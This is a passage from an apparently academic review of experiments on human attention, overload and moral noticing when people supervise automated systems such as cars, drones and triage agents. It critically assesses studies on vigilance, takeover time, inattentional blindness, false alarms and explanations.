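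Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the rule applies to complex workplaces. They accept that Onnasch and colleagues chose their studies by reasonable criteria, but argue that designers cannot deduce from any collection of such experiments how people will perform in a reasonably complex system. Following the sociologist Charles Perrow, they hold that simple and complex technologies differ in kind, because the behaviour of a complex system emerges from interactions that nobody can predict from its parts. They would prefer researchers to study complex workplaces directly and draw design principles from the results. In their own research in a nuclear control-room simulator, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they did not find the pattern that the rule predicts.

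Taken literally, the objection is too broad, because it would also rule out applying the nuclear results to any other complex workplace. A weaker version is more convincing. Licensed plant operators work in teams, know their plant well and have many sources of information, so they may stay informed in ways that a student at a simulator cannot. An experienced drone crew might do the same. But a crew can lose those advantages, for example if an employer cuts it to one person because the drones rarely need help.

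### Attention during automated driving

Driving experiments are useful because they directly measure how late drivers respond. Driving is also closer to ordinary life than watching gauges, although most experimenters still use simulators.

A partially automated car steers and keeps its distance from the car ahead, while the driver watches the road and stays ready to intervene. With "conditional" automation, the car also monitors the road and asks the driver to take over when necessary. The difference is like that between a drone operator who has to spot moral decisions unaided and one who is alerted to them.

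McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, reviewed 20 papers on drivers' vigilance during automation. The drivers usually had no other task, so competing work cannot explain these results, although it can explain those from the simulated cockpit. Researchers commonly found that drivers responded to dangerous events more slowly as a drive went on, and more slowly than in manual driving. In one experiment with 184 people, drivers felt less engaged after the drive than before it, especially if they had used automation. Drivers also reported more mind-wandering after automated driving.

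Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) tested hazard detection more directly in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*. Participants sat in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watched the road for hazards. As the drive went on, they detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly to the ones they did detect. They also found the task demanding and stressful. Laboratory vigilance tasks show the same pattern, and the experiment is good evidence that attention can drift even when no other work competes for it.

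The results may differ from those of the gauge experiment because a gauge fault was one of a few possible changes on a small display, whereas a hazard could take many forms in a scene full of harmless vehicles. Moral supervision is more like looking for hazards than watching gauges, so an operator with a single quiet feed might get worse over time, even though people with only the gauges to watch did well.

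Hazards are much more common in these experiments than on the road. According to an analysis that McWilliams and Ward cite, one automated vehicle needed its driver to intervene only once every 150 to 250 miles. At 60 miles an hour, that is about once every two and a half to four hours, but no drive in McWilliams and Ward's table of studies lasted longer than an hour. Some experimenters present many hazards to each driver, which lets them follow the decline but also teaches the driver to expect the next hazard. Others present a single hazard and compare people who meet it early with those who meet it late. The second method is more realistic but needs many more participants.

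Nearly all the reviewed studies used simulators, and just two took place on real roads. Drivers in a simulator cannot be hurt, which might make their attention drift sooner. But they also know that the experimenters are watching and have probably planned something, which might keep them unusually alert. It is hard to say which effect is stronger.

### Brain responses after a few minutes

Attention may fall before a driver has had time to get tired. Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher tested this in *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*. Twenty people drove a simulator at three speeds, with and without automation, for five to six minutes at a time. A tone sounded every second, and the driver pressed a button when it was the higher of two pitches. The researchers measured the P3, a brain response about 250 to 400 milliseconds after a tone that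 is generally stronger when people pay more attention to the tone.

The P3 was smaller during automated driving, and drivers rated the automated conditions as less mentally demanding. The smaller response fits Young and Stanton's theory of shrinking capacity. If the supply of attention were fixed, automation should have freed attention for the tones and made the response larger. The P3 also became smaller as the experiment went on, so the researchers attribute separate effects to automation and to time.

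Another explanation is that drivers were paying more attention to the road. The experimenters had warned them that the automation was not fully reliable and needed constant monitoring, and the car occasionally drifted in its lane. None of the participants had used automated driving before. Someone supervising an unfamiliar car might watch it closely and neglect the tones, which would reduce the P3 without reducing overall attention. The drivers' lower ratings of mental demand count against this explanation, but not decisively, because people may find it easy to watch a car closely for five minutes.

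Other work gives more direct reasons to worry about short periods of automation. The same paper cites an experiment by Louw and colleagues in which drivers responded to a possible collision in a less controlled way after less than five minutes of automation. But Saxby and colleagues found that engagement fell mainly after 30 minutes. Two processes may explain the difference, a quick adjustment to having less to do and a slower fatigue. If so, breaks would help only with the fatigue.

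Vasta and Biondi (2025) undertook a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, because earlier findings on partial automation conflicted. Some studies found that it leaves drivers with an unsuitable level of workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Studies also disagreed about whether drivers using partial automation look away from the road much more often.

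Part of the conflict may come from what drivers do with the attention that automation frees. De Winter and colleagues, in *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), concluded that drivers of automated cars can have better situation awareness than manual drivers if they have a reason to look for objects around them, but that their awareness gets worse if they take up other tasks. Automation therefore makes awareness depend more on what the driver chooses to do. The same may hold for an operator whose drones fly themselves, who could use the free time to study the streets below or to answer messages.

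### How long it takes to take over

Takeover time is usually measured from the request to take control, or from the event that makes it necessary, to the driver's first action. In *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined results from 129 studies and found an average of just under three seconds. Drivers took over faster in more urgent situations, when they had already experienced a takeover in the experiment, and when they were not holding a device or doing a visual task. They were also faster with an alert they could hear or feel than with a visual alert or none.

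An average takeover time of three seconds doesn't show that an operator who has forty seconds will respond in time. Experimenters often create emergencies in which drivers have to react quickly, and an average hides the slow responses that cause accidents. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to resume control without time pressure. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. Some of this variation is harmless, since a driver with no reason to hurry may sensibly look around first, but it shows that people can choose to take much longer than the minimum they need.

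A driver who has taken the wheel may also not be fully in control yet. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after automation ended. That is most of the drone operator's time window, though the comparison is loose because the operator doesn't have to steer. In both cases, the first action is a poor measure of readiness. An operator can press "halt" within three seconds of an alert, which may be right if halting is safe, but they may still be regaining the understanding they need to decide whether the drone should then climb, turn back or continue.

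### Drivers who looked at the obstacle and hit it

Drifting attention is only part of the problem, so keeping drivers' eyes on the road is not enough. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) worked with Volvo to test this on a track. Drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car for about 30 minutes while following another vehicle. The vehicle ahead then changed lanes to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. The automated car did not respond to the obstacle, so the driver had to brake or steer.

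Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the experimenters had explicitly told them about the system's limits and their responsibility to supervise it. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) hit the obstacle while looking at it. Unlike the supervising driver of the automated test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, they had not looked away from the road, so a device that monitored only their eyes and hands would not have detected a problem.

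Victor and colleagues conclude that the drivers expected the car to deal with the obstacle and did not understand that they had to act. Their attention could still have drifted, because people can look at something while thinking about something else, but that is a less natural explanation for drivers who kept looking at an obstacle in their path.

The result could support either of the other explanations, complacency or lost situation awareness. These drivers trusted the car too much, but they also failed to anticipate what it would do, and anticipation is part of situation awareness. The two explanations are easy to separate when complacency means not checking the automation, but they overlap when someone checks it and draws the wrong conclusion. It may then be more useful to ask whether a driver would have acted sooner if they had known that the car would not brake. If so, better information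 about what the car will do should help, but another reminder to look at the road probably would not.

The test track limits the conclusion. Participants may have assumed that nobody would let them have a serious accident, which would make them slower to intervene than on a public road. A driver might also reasonably decide that a garbage bag is not worth an emergency manoeuvre. The 28 per cent figure combines collisions with bags and cars, so it does not estimate the share of drivers who would hit a stationary car in traffic.

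This experiment is more worrying for moral supervision than the vigilance experiments are. A drone operator could notice the civilians in good time but assume that whoever planned the flight had already accounted for them. The drone's steady course could seem to confirm this, since the operator might expect it to react if something were wrong. The drivers on the track at least knew that a car should not run into another car. An operator may have no equally obvious rule about how low a drone may fly over strangers, which makes it easier to accept what the drone is already doing.

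## Experiments on too much information and too many tasks

The drivers on Volvo's test track had only one road to watch, but an operator with several feeds, a message window and a list of warnings may be looking in the wrong place. Too much information can harm detection because people attend to a smaller part of the scene, lose time switching between tasks, stay with one task while another becomes urgent, or overlook an important item among many unimportant ones.

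### Narrowed attention

In an experiment by Hughes-Hallett and colleagues, 73 surgeons and surgical residents watched a video of an operation. Some only watched, while others counted the movements of two instruments. The video also showed two unexpected foreign objects, a suture in the centre of the picture and a swab near the edge. About 90 per cent of each group noticed the suture. Only 8 per cent of those who counted noticed the swab, compared with 47 per cent of those who only watched.

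Counting therefore seems to have narrowed people's attention to the middle of the picture, where it did not make them miss more. A drone operator following a suspect in the centre of a feed could similarly miss a family at its edge. But the size of the difference is probably a poor guide to supervision, because the comparison was with people who had no task, and a supervisor always has one. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), who reviewed this experiment and others in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, add that anyone who spotted one foreign object had a reason to look for more.

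Radiologists who have found one abnormality in an image are less likely to find another, in part because they may stop searching. Similarly, an operator who has just identified a man with a knife may stop searching and miss the children behind him, who matter just as much to the decision.

### One operator, several vehicles

In simulations, the number of uncrewed vehicles that one person can control depends on how much the vehicles can do by themselves. Cummings and Mitchell cite experiments in which operators controlled from 1 to 12 aircraft, or from 1 to 8 ground vehicles. The limit of 16 missiles mentioned earlier comes from work by Cummings and Guerlain. Cummings and Mitchell also cite that work, among other studies, for the 70 per cent limit on utilisation.

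In the missile experiment, 13 or 14 people worked in each condition. With 16 missiles, their performance and situation awareness both fell, and the time they spent on tasks reached its limit. Cummings and colleagues report the same pattern whether new targets appeared every four minutes or every two. In the queue model, doubling the rate of events per vehicle does as much harm as doubling the number of vehicles. The experiment, however, suggests that the number of vehicles also matters in itself, perhaps because an operator must track each missile even when it requires no action.

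In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, participants used four aircraft to destroy air defences on a schedule. Each participant did one session with 7 changes to the plan and one with 13. They typically failed by forgetting to arm and fire, which left an aircraft circling over its target, or by letting an aircraft fly into a dangerous area without redirecting it. Most of the waiting time arose because operators had not noticed a problem and so had not started to decide what to do. Such waits made up 63 per cent of all waiting time in the session with 7 changes and 72 per cent in the session with 13.

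Switching between aircraft also takes time, because the operator has to recall the next one's mission before solving its problem. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure this delay, because their software recorded when a participant turned to an aircraft but not when the participant understood its situation. Their average interaction time therefore includes an unknown amount of reorientation. In the earlier example of the civilians, ten seconds of reorientation would have used up all the operator's spare time.

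The simulation also produced a clear case of people holding on to one task for too long. To prevent overload, one version of the software highlighted periods when several aircraft would need attention at once and recommended changes to the schedule, such as requesting a later strike. However, a change that removed one conflict sometimes created another, and participants who had nothing else to do became fixated on perfecting the schedule. Meanwhile, aircraft with current problems waited. In the busier session, they waited as long for participants with the recommendations as for those who had only a table of times. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that participants with the recommendations were no longer effectively controlling their four aircraft.

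This looks like the cognitive lock-up in Neerincx's scheme, except that it started in spare moments. If designers give underloaded operators a useful extra task to keep them alert, the task may absorb them more than monitoring does. Only three people used each version of the software, though, so the fixation might reflect the habits of one or two of them.

### Experts who look and do not see

In the best-known study of experts overlooking things, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of CT scans for lung nodules, which are abnormal growths. The last set also contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists missed it, as did all 25 people without medical training in a second experiment. Eye tracking showed that more than half of the radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked directly at it.

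Psychologists call this inattentional blindness: people fail to notice a fully visible but unexpected object because they are attending to something else. The gorilla has no medical meaning, so a radiologist can ignore it without harming the diagnosis. Williams and colleagues ran an experiment more relevant to supervision, in which fifty radiologists looked for nodules in seven chest scans, the last of which also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Two-thirds of them did not report the mass, and 30 per cent did not report the nodes. More of them may have missed the mass because it lay outside the chest wall and they were searching inside it.

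What people expect strongly affects what they notice. In a study that Hults and colleagues describe, neuroradiologists doing a routine reading of brain scans missed lesions in 21 of 60 patients. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in 55.5 of the 60 patients on average. Supervisors should therefore do better if told what to look for. A list of morally sensitive events (people in distress, children, ambulances) would probably help, but it would do little to help supervisors notice events that aren't on it.

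Experience may help, but the evidence is mixed. In a simulated traffic stop, about 33 per cent of experienced police officers missed a gun on the dashboard, compared with 58 per cent of trainees. When 699 anaesthetists and residents assessed a case whose chest X-ray contained a gorilla's head, only 4.9 per cent reported it, and years of experience made little difference. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* notes that skilled basketball players were better than novices at spotting a gorilla in a basketball video, but its subtitle states that expertise can also increase inattentional blindness. These findings may differ because experience teaches people where to look. This helps a police officer whose training covers guns, but it could hurt when something important appears where experience has taught people not to look.

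Employers probably cannot solve the problem by choosing more able staff either. Hults and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 38 articles that found little relation between people's cognitive abilities and whether they noticed unexpected objects. Those abilities do predict how well people divide their attention between things they know may appear. Because of this difference, Hults and colleagues insist on a strict definition of inattentional blindness and think that most of the 14 medical papers they reviewed do not clearly demonstrate it. For example, a radiologist knows that a scan may show something besides nodules, so missing a breast mass may be a failure to divide attention rather than inattentional blindness.

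The same distinction applies to the drone operator. If the operator's instructions mention civilians, overlooking them is a failure to divide attention, which better selection and training might make less common. A kind of moral problem that the operator has never considered would be unexpected in the strict sense.

Pammer and colleagues' experiment in *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* comes closest to testing a morally sensitive signal. Participants viewed photographs taken from inside a car, each for 1.5 seconds, and judged whether it was safe to drive there. One photograph unexpectedly included a person. Ten per cent of participants did not report a child running towards the road, and over half did not report an adult or child standing close to it. Participants were looking for hazards, so the people in the photographs were relevant to their task.

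The difference between the running child and the people standing still is worrying. In laboratory tasks, people are better at noticing unexpected objects that resemble what they are looking for, and a running child looks more like a road hazard than someone standing on the pavement does. A drone operator looks for suspicious behaviour, and so may miss people who are sleeping, praying or waiting for a bus, even when their presence should change the drone's course. The comparison is loose because a 1.5-second glance is much shorter than most drone footage. Participants also only had to report seeing a person, and those who did might not have recognised a moral problem if the picture had contained one.

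### Alarms that are often wrong

Alarms can help a supervisor who overlooks things, but they can also cause overload. According to Cummings and colleagues, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant faced hundreds of alarms and warnings within a very short time during the 1979 accident. They concentrated on several wrong hypotheses and ignored some of the information that did not fit. However, they also lacked the readings they most needed, because no instrument showed the level of coolant in the core and nothing indicated that a relief valve had stuck open. We cannot tell from the accident how they would have done with the same instruments and fewer alarms.

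Alarms for morally sensitive events would probably be false very often. If 97 per cent of them were false, like the needless interventions in the earlier model, the operator would have to examine more than 30 alarms to find one event that mattered.

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments for the US Army Research Laboratory that show how people respond to a less extreme rate of false alarms. Participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles: their own crewed vehicle, an uncrewed ground vehicle and a drone. When the convoy approached a possible danger, a program called RoboLeader recommended another route, and the participant had to accept or reject it. One third of the recommendations were wrong, because the original route was safe. A wrong recommendation works much like a false alarm, although it also includes a response.

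Meanwhile, participants watched camera feeds for threats and received messages roughly every thirty seconds, some of them meant for other units. In each mission, they also answered 18 questions about the situation. A commander told them by message whether each danger was still present, so they always had enough information to choose the right route without RoboLeader.

In the first experiment, 60 people each completed three missions of about 30 minutes. Over the three missions, RoboLeader made 12 correct and 6 wrong recommendations. It gave one group no reasons. For another group it added a reason, such as a possible roadside bomb. The remaining group got the reason and the age of the information behind it, for example one hour. There were 20 people in each group, and these were their average results:

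| What RoboLeader gave | Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 6 | Correct recommendations rejected, out of 12 | Trust in RoboLeader, from 12 to 84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 59 |
| Recommendation and reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 54 |
| Recommendation, reason and age of information | 2.65 | 0.75 | 62 |

Although one recommendation in three was wrong, people did not ignore the program, and each group rejected fewer than 10 per cent of the correct recommendations. People who were given no reasons for the recommendations accepted more than half of the wrong ones. They chose the right route 14.1 times out of 18 on average, while someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 12.

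These conditions were fairly undemanding. A recommendation came about once every five minutes, and after a participant acknowledged it, the simulation paused until they made a choice. An operator facing hundreds of alarms while the drones kept flying would have a much stronger reason to ignore some of them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people comply with false alarms when complying is easy, but weak evidence about how they respond to floods of alarms.

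### How much should a system explain?

More reasoning helped at first. People who received a reason accepted about a third as many wrong recommendations as people who received none. They were also better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones, so the improvement was not just a general increase in suspicion. Calculated from the group averages, d′ was about 1.4 without a reason and 2.2 with one. Participants could probably use the reason to work out which of the commander's messages to check. For example, if RoboLeader recommended a detour because of a possible bomb and the commander had already reported that the danger was over, the mistake was easy to see.

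Adding the age of the information undid most of the benefit. Wrong acceptances rose to 2.65, significantly more than with the reason alone, and d′ fell to about 1.7. Correct route choices also fell, from 15.7 to 14.7, but not significantly.

Wright and colleagues had predicted this pattern because they expected too much reasoning to overload people, and they describe the participants as beginning to be overwhelmed. Their measurements fit that explanation poorly. The added information was a single number, and the simulation paused to let participants consider it for as long as they liked. Overall workload ratings did not differ between the groups, and the people given the most information reported less time pressure and frustration than those given the reason alone.

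Wright and colleagues prefer another explanation, which seems better. The age of a report does not show how reliable the report is, and participants had no rule for taking age into account. A bomb reported six hours ago may still be there or may be gone. Given this ambiguity, people deferred to RoboLeader. If this explanation is right, designers should think less about how much detail to show and more about whether the supervisor can use it.

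However, the people who received the extra information were the most aware of what was around the convoy. Wright and colleagues suspect that these participants achieved this by neglecting the choice of route, but they also tended to be better at anticipating what would happen next. A designer who measured only situation awareness would have chosen the version with the most information.

Asking users which version they trusted most would have led to the same choice. People used RoboLeader best when they had the reason alone, but that was also when they trusted it least. The other two groups trusted it more and accepted more of its mistakes. The group with the reason alone may have trusted the program less because they caught its errors. If so, their low trust is a sign of good supervision.

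In the second experiment, participants also received information about the alternative route, whereas those in the first knew only about their current route. Access to the reasoning now had little effect on how often people accepted wrong recommendations. The ambiguous detail again seemed to encourage complacency, with worse performance and quicker decisions. Differences between individuals mattered more than in the first experiment. Wright and colleagues conclude that knowing more about the surroundings may offset some of the harm from badly chosen explanations.

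The two experiments do not support a simple rule that less information is better. A short reason helped people who knew little about their options and mattered less to people who could compare the options themselves. A detail that participants could not interpret did harm in the first experiment and probably in the second.

The implications for moral supervision are less clear. A drone that recommends climbing "because there are people below" gives its operator something to check on the screen, just as the possible bomb did. But no message can confirm that a group's privacy matters less than finding a suspect in the way that the convoy's commander could confirm that a danger had passed. Explanations in medical triage raise this kind of question more directly.

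### Students and half-hour missions

The vehicle experiments used short sessions, and many of the participants were students. Missions lasted 30 minutes in both the four-aircraft simulation and the first convoy experiment. The 12 people in the aircraft simulation were students, reserve officer trainees and serving military personnel, none of whom had operated uncrewed aircraft in real operations. The convoy's supervisors were recruited through a university's recruitment system and had an average age of 21. The medical experiments relied more on professionals, but at least 4 of the 14 papers in Hults and colleagues' review tested students. The medical tasks, such as reading seven scans or watching a video, were also much shorter than a working day.

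Short sessions are less of a problem here than in research on vigilance, because overload can occur within moments. The participants' inexperience is a more serious problem. Experienced operators can recognise many situations without working them out, so the same number of aircraft should load them less, and a limit found with students may be too low for them. The limit could also be too high for daily work, because participants in a half-hour experiment are fresh and know that it will soon be over.

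The convoy experiment's published averages have a further bias because they leave out three of the 76 participants, who fell asleep during their sessions. For most participants, the job was demanding, with four things to do at once, but at least three seem to have found it dull enough to sleep through or were too tired to do it.

### Is the display to blame?

People can take in a great deal from a good display, so the participants may have struggled because the information was badly arranged rather than because there was too much of it. Testing this requires an experiment that keeps the information the same and changes only its presentation.

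One such experiment, by Dixon and colleagues, supports the objection. They had 50 ear, nose and throat surgeons and residents steer a camera through a model of a head with the help of navigation data. Half saw the data on top of the camera picture, and half saw it on a second screen. A screw that should not have been there was in view. Only 8 of the 25 people with the overlay noticed it, compared with 15 of the 25 with a second screen, and the overlay did not improve their navigation. An overlay may save eye movements, but it can also hide what is beneath it or draw attention away from it.

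The model also contained a more serious problem, an optic nerve in a dangerous position. One person with the overlay noticed it, and nobody with the second screen did. The second screen helped people see the screw, a conspicuous object that did not belong, but it did not help them notice a subtle problem that required interpretation. Many morally sensitive events are subtle in the same way.

Moving information to another screen does not stop it from distracting people either. In an experiment by Marcus and colleagues, nine out of ten people who had no navigation images noticed a stray surgical clip. With images on a separate screen, four out of ten noticed it, and with various overlays, between two and four did. The images made people faster and more precise at their assigned task, so measuring only that task would have missed the problem. With ten people per group, the differences between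 the separate screen and the overlays mean little, but the drop from nine to four suggests that extra information can distract people wherever it appears.

In a similar comparison in Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, some participants saw the flight schedule as a table and others saw it as coloured timelines, which made conflicts between aircraft visible at a glance. Participants took about as long to deal with each aircraft with either display, and in the busier session problems went unnoticed for, if anything, longer on average with the timelines. The groups were too small to rule out a benefit, but the result does not support the idea that a better layout would have solved the problem.

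The strongest evidence against the objection comes from the surgeons who counted instrument movements. Far fewer of them saw the swab than did people who watched the same video without counting. Adding an overlay to the picture made little difference. This shows that the amount of work matters even when the display stays the same. The objection may still be partly right about the amount of information on a screen, because the result does not show that it matters when the work stays the same.

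Simplifying a display can remove information that users need. When Cummings and Bruni showed military personnel two displays for assigning missiles to missions, the users generally agreed that the detailed one caused too much work. But they also felt that the graphical one, which summarised the data and used an algorithm to narrow down the options, left out detail they needed to understand the problem fully. These were early reactions, not measurements of performance. The complaint is serious for moral supervision because the designer has to decide in advance which details are safe to remove. For example, a symbol for "person" on a map is easier to read than a video of a crowded street, but it does not show that the person is carrying a child.

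## Experiments in which the decision is a moral one

An overloaded or underloaded supervisor might fail to notice that a moral decision is needed, might judge the matter differently, or might take longer to reach the same judgement. Experiments with gauges and lung scans are useful evidence about noticing and speed, but their participants had no moral judgement to make. Other researchers have given people moral decisions, but most studied judgement and very few studied noticing.

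### Hurrying past someone in need

The best-known experiment on moral noticing involves no automation. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 seminary students to another building to give a short talk. Some were to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan, who stops to help an injured stranger, and others about jobs for seminary graduates. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed and groaned. The experimenters had told some students they were late, some that they were just on time, and others that they had a few minutes to spare.

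Five of the 8 students with time to spare offered help, as did 10 of the 22 who were on time, but only 1 of the 10 who were late. The subject of the talk made no significant difference.

In interviews afterwards, most of the hurried students mentioned the man and thought, on reflection, that he might have needed help. Darley and Batson concluded that many of them had not realised this as they walked past. These students had seen the man but had not recognised a moral matter. Other students apparently did recognise it and felt torn between helping the man and helping the experimenter, who was relying on them.

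The interviews are weak evidence for this distinction, since "I didn't realise" is also a convenient excuse. The groups were also small, and the students were hurried but not overloaded. The experiment shows that people under time pressure can pass by someone in need, but it doesn't show that watching twelve video feeds, or one quiet feed for an hour, would have the same effect.

### Judgement under load

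Later experiments occupied people's attention more directly. Joshua Greene and colleagues published the most influential one in 2008, using dilemmas such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five people. Pushing him is the utilitarian answer because it saves more lives. According to Greene's theory, the thought of pushing someone to his death prompts a quick emotional refusal, and people need cognitive control to override it. A second task that uses up this control should therefore make utilitarian answers slower or rarer.

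According to *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of the theory, each dilemma appeared on the screen one character at a time while digits scrolled past beneath it. Participants under load also had to press a key whenever they saw a 5. As predicted, they took longer to give utilitarian answers.

Other teams found that load changed the answers themselves. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* cites experiments in which people gave fewer utilitarian answers while remembering a pattern of dots or a string of digits, but it describes the influence of load as still debated. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* cites similar findings and one opposite finding. It also cites two studies in which sleep-deprived people took longer to reach utilitarian judgements. Those studies come closest to the situation of a drowsy operator,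 although a night without sleep is a much stronger treatment than an afternoon of dull work.

A much larger test found no effect. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, 543 people who answered moral dilemmas under time pressure gave utilitarian answers 48.6 per cent of the time, compared with 45.3 per cent for 559 people who answered after a delay. In a separate experiment, 143 people under cognitive load gave slightly fewer utilitarian answers than 168 who had no extra task. Neither difference was significant. The differences also went in opposite directions, but if both treatments simply prevented deliberation, they should have moved the answers the same way.

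This evidence suggests that a busy supervisor will judge more slowly, but it gives little reason to expect a very different judgement. Even a reliable change in judgement would not show that load makes moral judgement worse, because people disagree about whether it is right to push the man. The experiments also could not show whether load makes people fail to notice a moral choice, because participants read a text that set out the choice for them.

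### Triage with an artificial assistant

Two studies from TNO come closer to supervision. Both simulated a hospital during a pandemic, where participants sent each patient to intensive care, to an ordinary ward or home. There were too few beds, so participants sometimes had to choose between patients with equal medical need. Delay also mattered morally, because patients got worse while they waited.

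Each study tested three ways of dividing the work with a software agent:

- In the advice design, the agent gave information and a recommendation, and the person decided.
- In the shared design, the person and the agent each took some of the patients.
- In the autonomous design, the agent decided about every patient, using moral preferences that the person had stated beforehand.

Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, tested the designs with seven health professionals, four of whom had done triage as volunteers. The professionals triaged 16 patients alone and a new set of 16 under each design while thinking aloud, and the experimenters interviewed them after each round. The professionals rated both the scenario and its pressures at about 76 out of 100 for realism.

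Participants made little use of the agent's explanations. With the advice design, they felt they did not have enough time to take them in, and one complained that "all that text took too much time to read". They still rated the explanations as slightly useful afterwards (3.4 out of 5 on average). Another participant ignored the explanations because he thought the agent represented other doctors.

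Many of the professionals made the same assumption about the advice, and changed their decision when the advice differed from their own opinion. But the advice reflected the choices of ten non-experts, who had assigned care with no limit on beds. This misplaced trust is more worrying than the unread explanations, because it led people to give up moral judgements they had already made.

The shared design resembles the "human moral decision maker" design. The agent kept the patients it classed as straightforward and passed the morally difficult ones to the professional, who could overrule this allocation. Five participants found it hard to keep an overview. They felt they had to follow the agent's patients as well as their own, because the agent might fill the last intensive-care bed. Others trusted the agent and concentrated on their own patients.

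A machine that takes over routine decisions may save its supervisor less work than expected if those decisions use the same scarce resource as the moral ones. For example, if several drones shared a single police patrol, each routine call to the patrol would affect what the drone operator could do when a moral decision came up.

In the autonomous design, the professionals could only watch. All of them found it uncomfortable, and four said they lacked the motivation to supervise because the pace left them stressed and without an overview. One explained, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients". These participants had no action to take and too much information to follow. A single workload score could miss this combination, since the first would lower the score and the second would raise it.

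The study cannot show how much of this was due to time pressure, because every round had the same kind of pressure. The professionals' own account is plausible, but thinking aloud also took time and attention they could have spent on the explanations. Everyone also went through the designs in the same order, ending with the autonomous one, so tiredness may have caused some of the low motivation.

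### Less moral load, but also less involvement

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with 21 people aged 19 to 47 with no medical background. Participants all did the task alone first, then tried the three designs in random order. In this version of the shared design, they chose which patients to give to the agent. Each round had 16 patients, three intensive-care beds and six ward beds.

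The study mainly tested ways to measure meaningful human control, which the researchers divided into three parts. They measured subjective control with a questionnaire and by asking whether participants were content with particular decisions. For normative control, they counted how many decisions a medical expert considered compatible with the ethical guidelines. For moral control, they compared each decision with the participant's stated views about age, gender, marital status and profession. They also measured moral load, the effort of considering and applying moral principles.

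Participants reported lower moral load in the autonomous design than in either of the others or when they worked alone. They also liked the autonomous design least, and several told the experimenter that they felt less involved. The lower load is unsurprising, since one question asked whether they had made choices they would have been reluctant to make in real life, and in the autonomous design they made no choices during the task. A low score could therefore mean relief or only that the question no longer applied.

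According to the paper's abstract, people could exercise more control in the advice and shared designs, but their own ratings of control did not differ significantly between designs. Compared with the autonomous design, decisions in those two designs followed the guidelines more often, most often in the shared design, and more of the simulated patients survived. The evidence for more control is therefore what the teams decided, not how much control people felt they had. The study had 21 participants, so it could have missed a moderate difference in the ratings.

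Following the guidelines is also an imperfect sign of good moral judgement. Only 54 per cent of decisions complied, largely because there were not enough beds. Many participants sent a severely ill but fit patient to the ward to keep an intensive-care bed for someone who might need it more, which broke the guidelines but may have been better for the patients as a group.

The measure of moral control didn't work. Participants' decisions were unrelated to their stated values, even when they worked alone. Van den Bosch and colleagues suspect that their abstract questions were a poor way to find out what people value. The autonomous design points to a further problem. The researchers had programmed the agent with participants' stated values, yet its decisions did not match them either (average −0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1). If the measure could not detect those values in the agent's decisions,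 it was unlikely to detect them in the participants' own.

Neither study tested moral noticing. Every patient appeared on the screen and waited for a decision, so nobody could overlook one the way an operator can overlook a group of civilians. The shared design in the 2021 study could have tested it if the researchers had made the agent keep a few morally difficult patients for itself and recorded how often the professionals took them back.

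### Advice on when to attack

Adriana Salatino and colleagues at Belgium's Royal Military Academy used a simpler task that produced more decisions per person. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023), 31 cadets played drone operators who looked at a grid of 2,500 cells. A white cell was an enemy, and each light grey cell was ten allied soldiers. If a cadet held fire when there was an enemy, five allied soldiers died. An attack killed the enemy but could also kill 10, 20 or 30 allies if they were nearby, with a probability of 10 to 50 per cent depending on distance.

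The cadets did the task with three levels of support. At the lowest level, the system only marked the area of danger around the enemy. The middle level added a scale that showed the risk to allies, and the highest level replaced that scale with a recommendation on whether to attack.

When an enemy was present, cadets attacked in 99 per cent of trials if no allies were at risk and in 54 per cent if allies were at risk. They attacked in 1 per cent of trials when there was no enemy. With an enemy present, they took 4.6 seconds to decide on average when allies were at risk and 2.3 seconds when they were not. The level of support did not significantly change how often they attacked. The recommendations significantly increased the share of choices with the lowest expected losses compared with the risk scale (96 against 93 per cent), but not compared with the most basic support (94 per cent).

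Salatino and colleagues treat the trials with allies at risk as moral dilemmas, but people can solve many of them by arithmetic. If 20 allies have a 40 per cent chance of being killed, attacking loses eight lives on average and holding fire loses five. Of the 15 combinations of numbers and probabilities, attacking loses fewer lives in seven, more in seven and the same number in one. Someone who just compared the two figures would attack in 47 to 53 per cent of these trials, which is very close to how often the cadets attacked. The researchers acknowledge that the losses may have been too easy to work out. The task is therefore a better test of whether support helps people calculate than of whether it changes their moral views.

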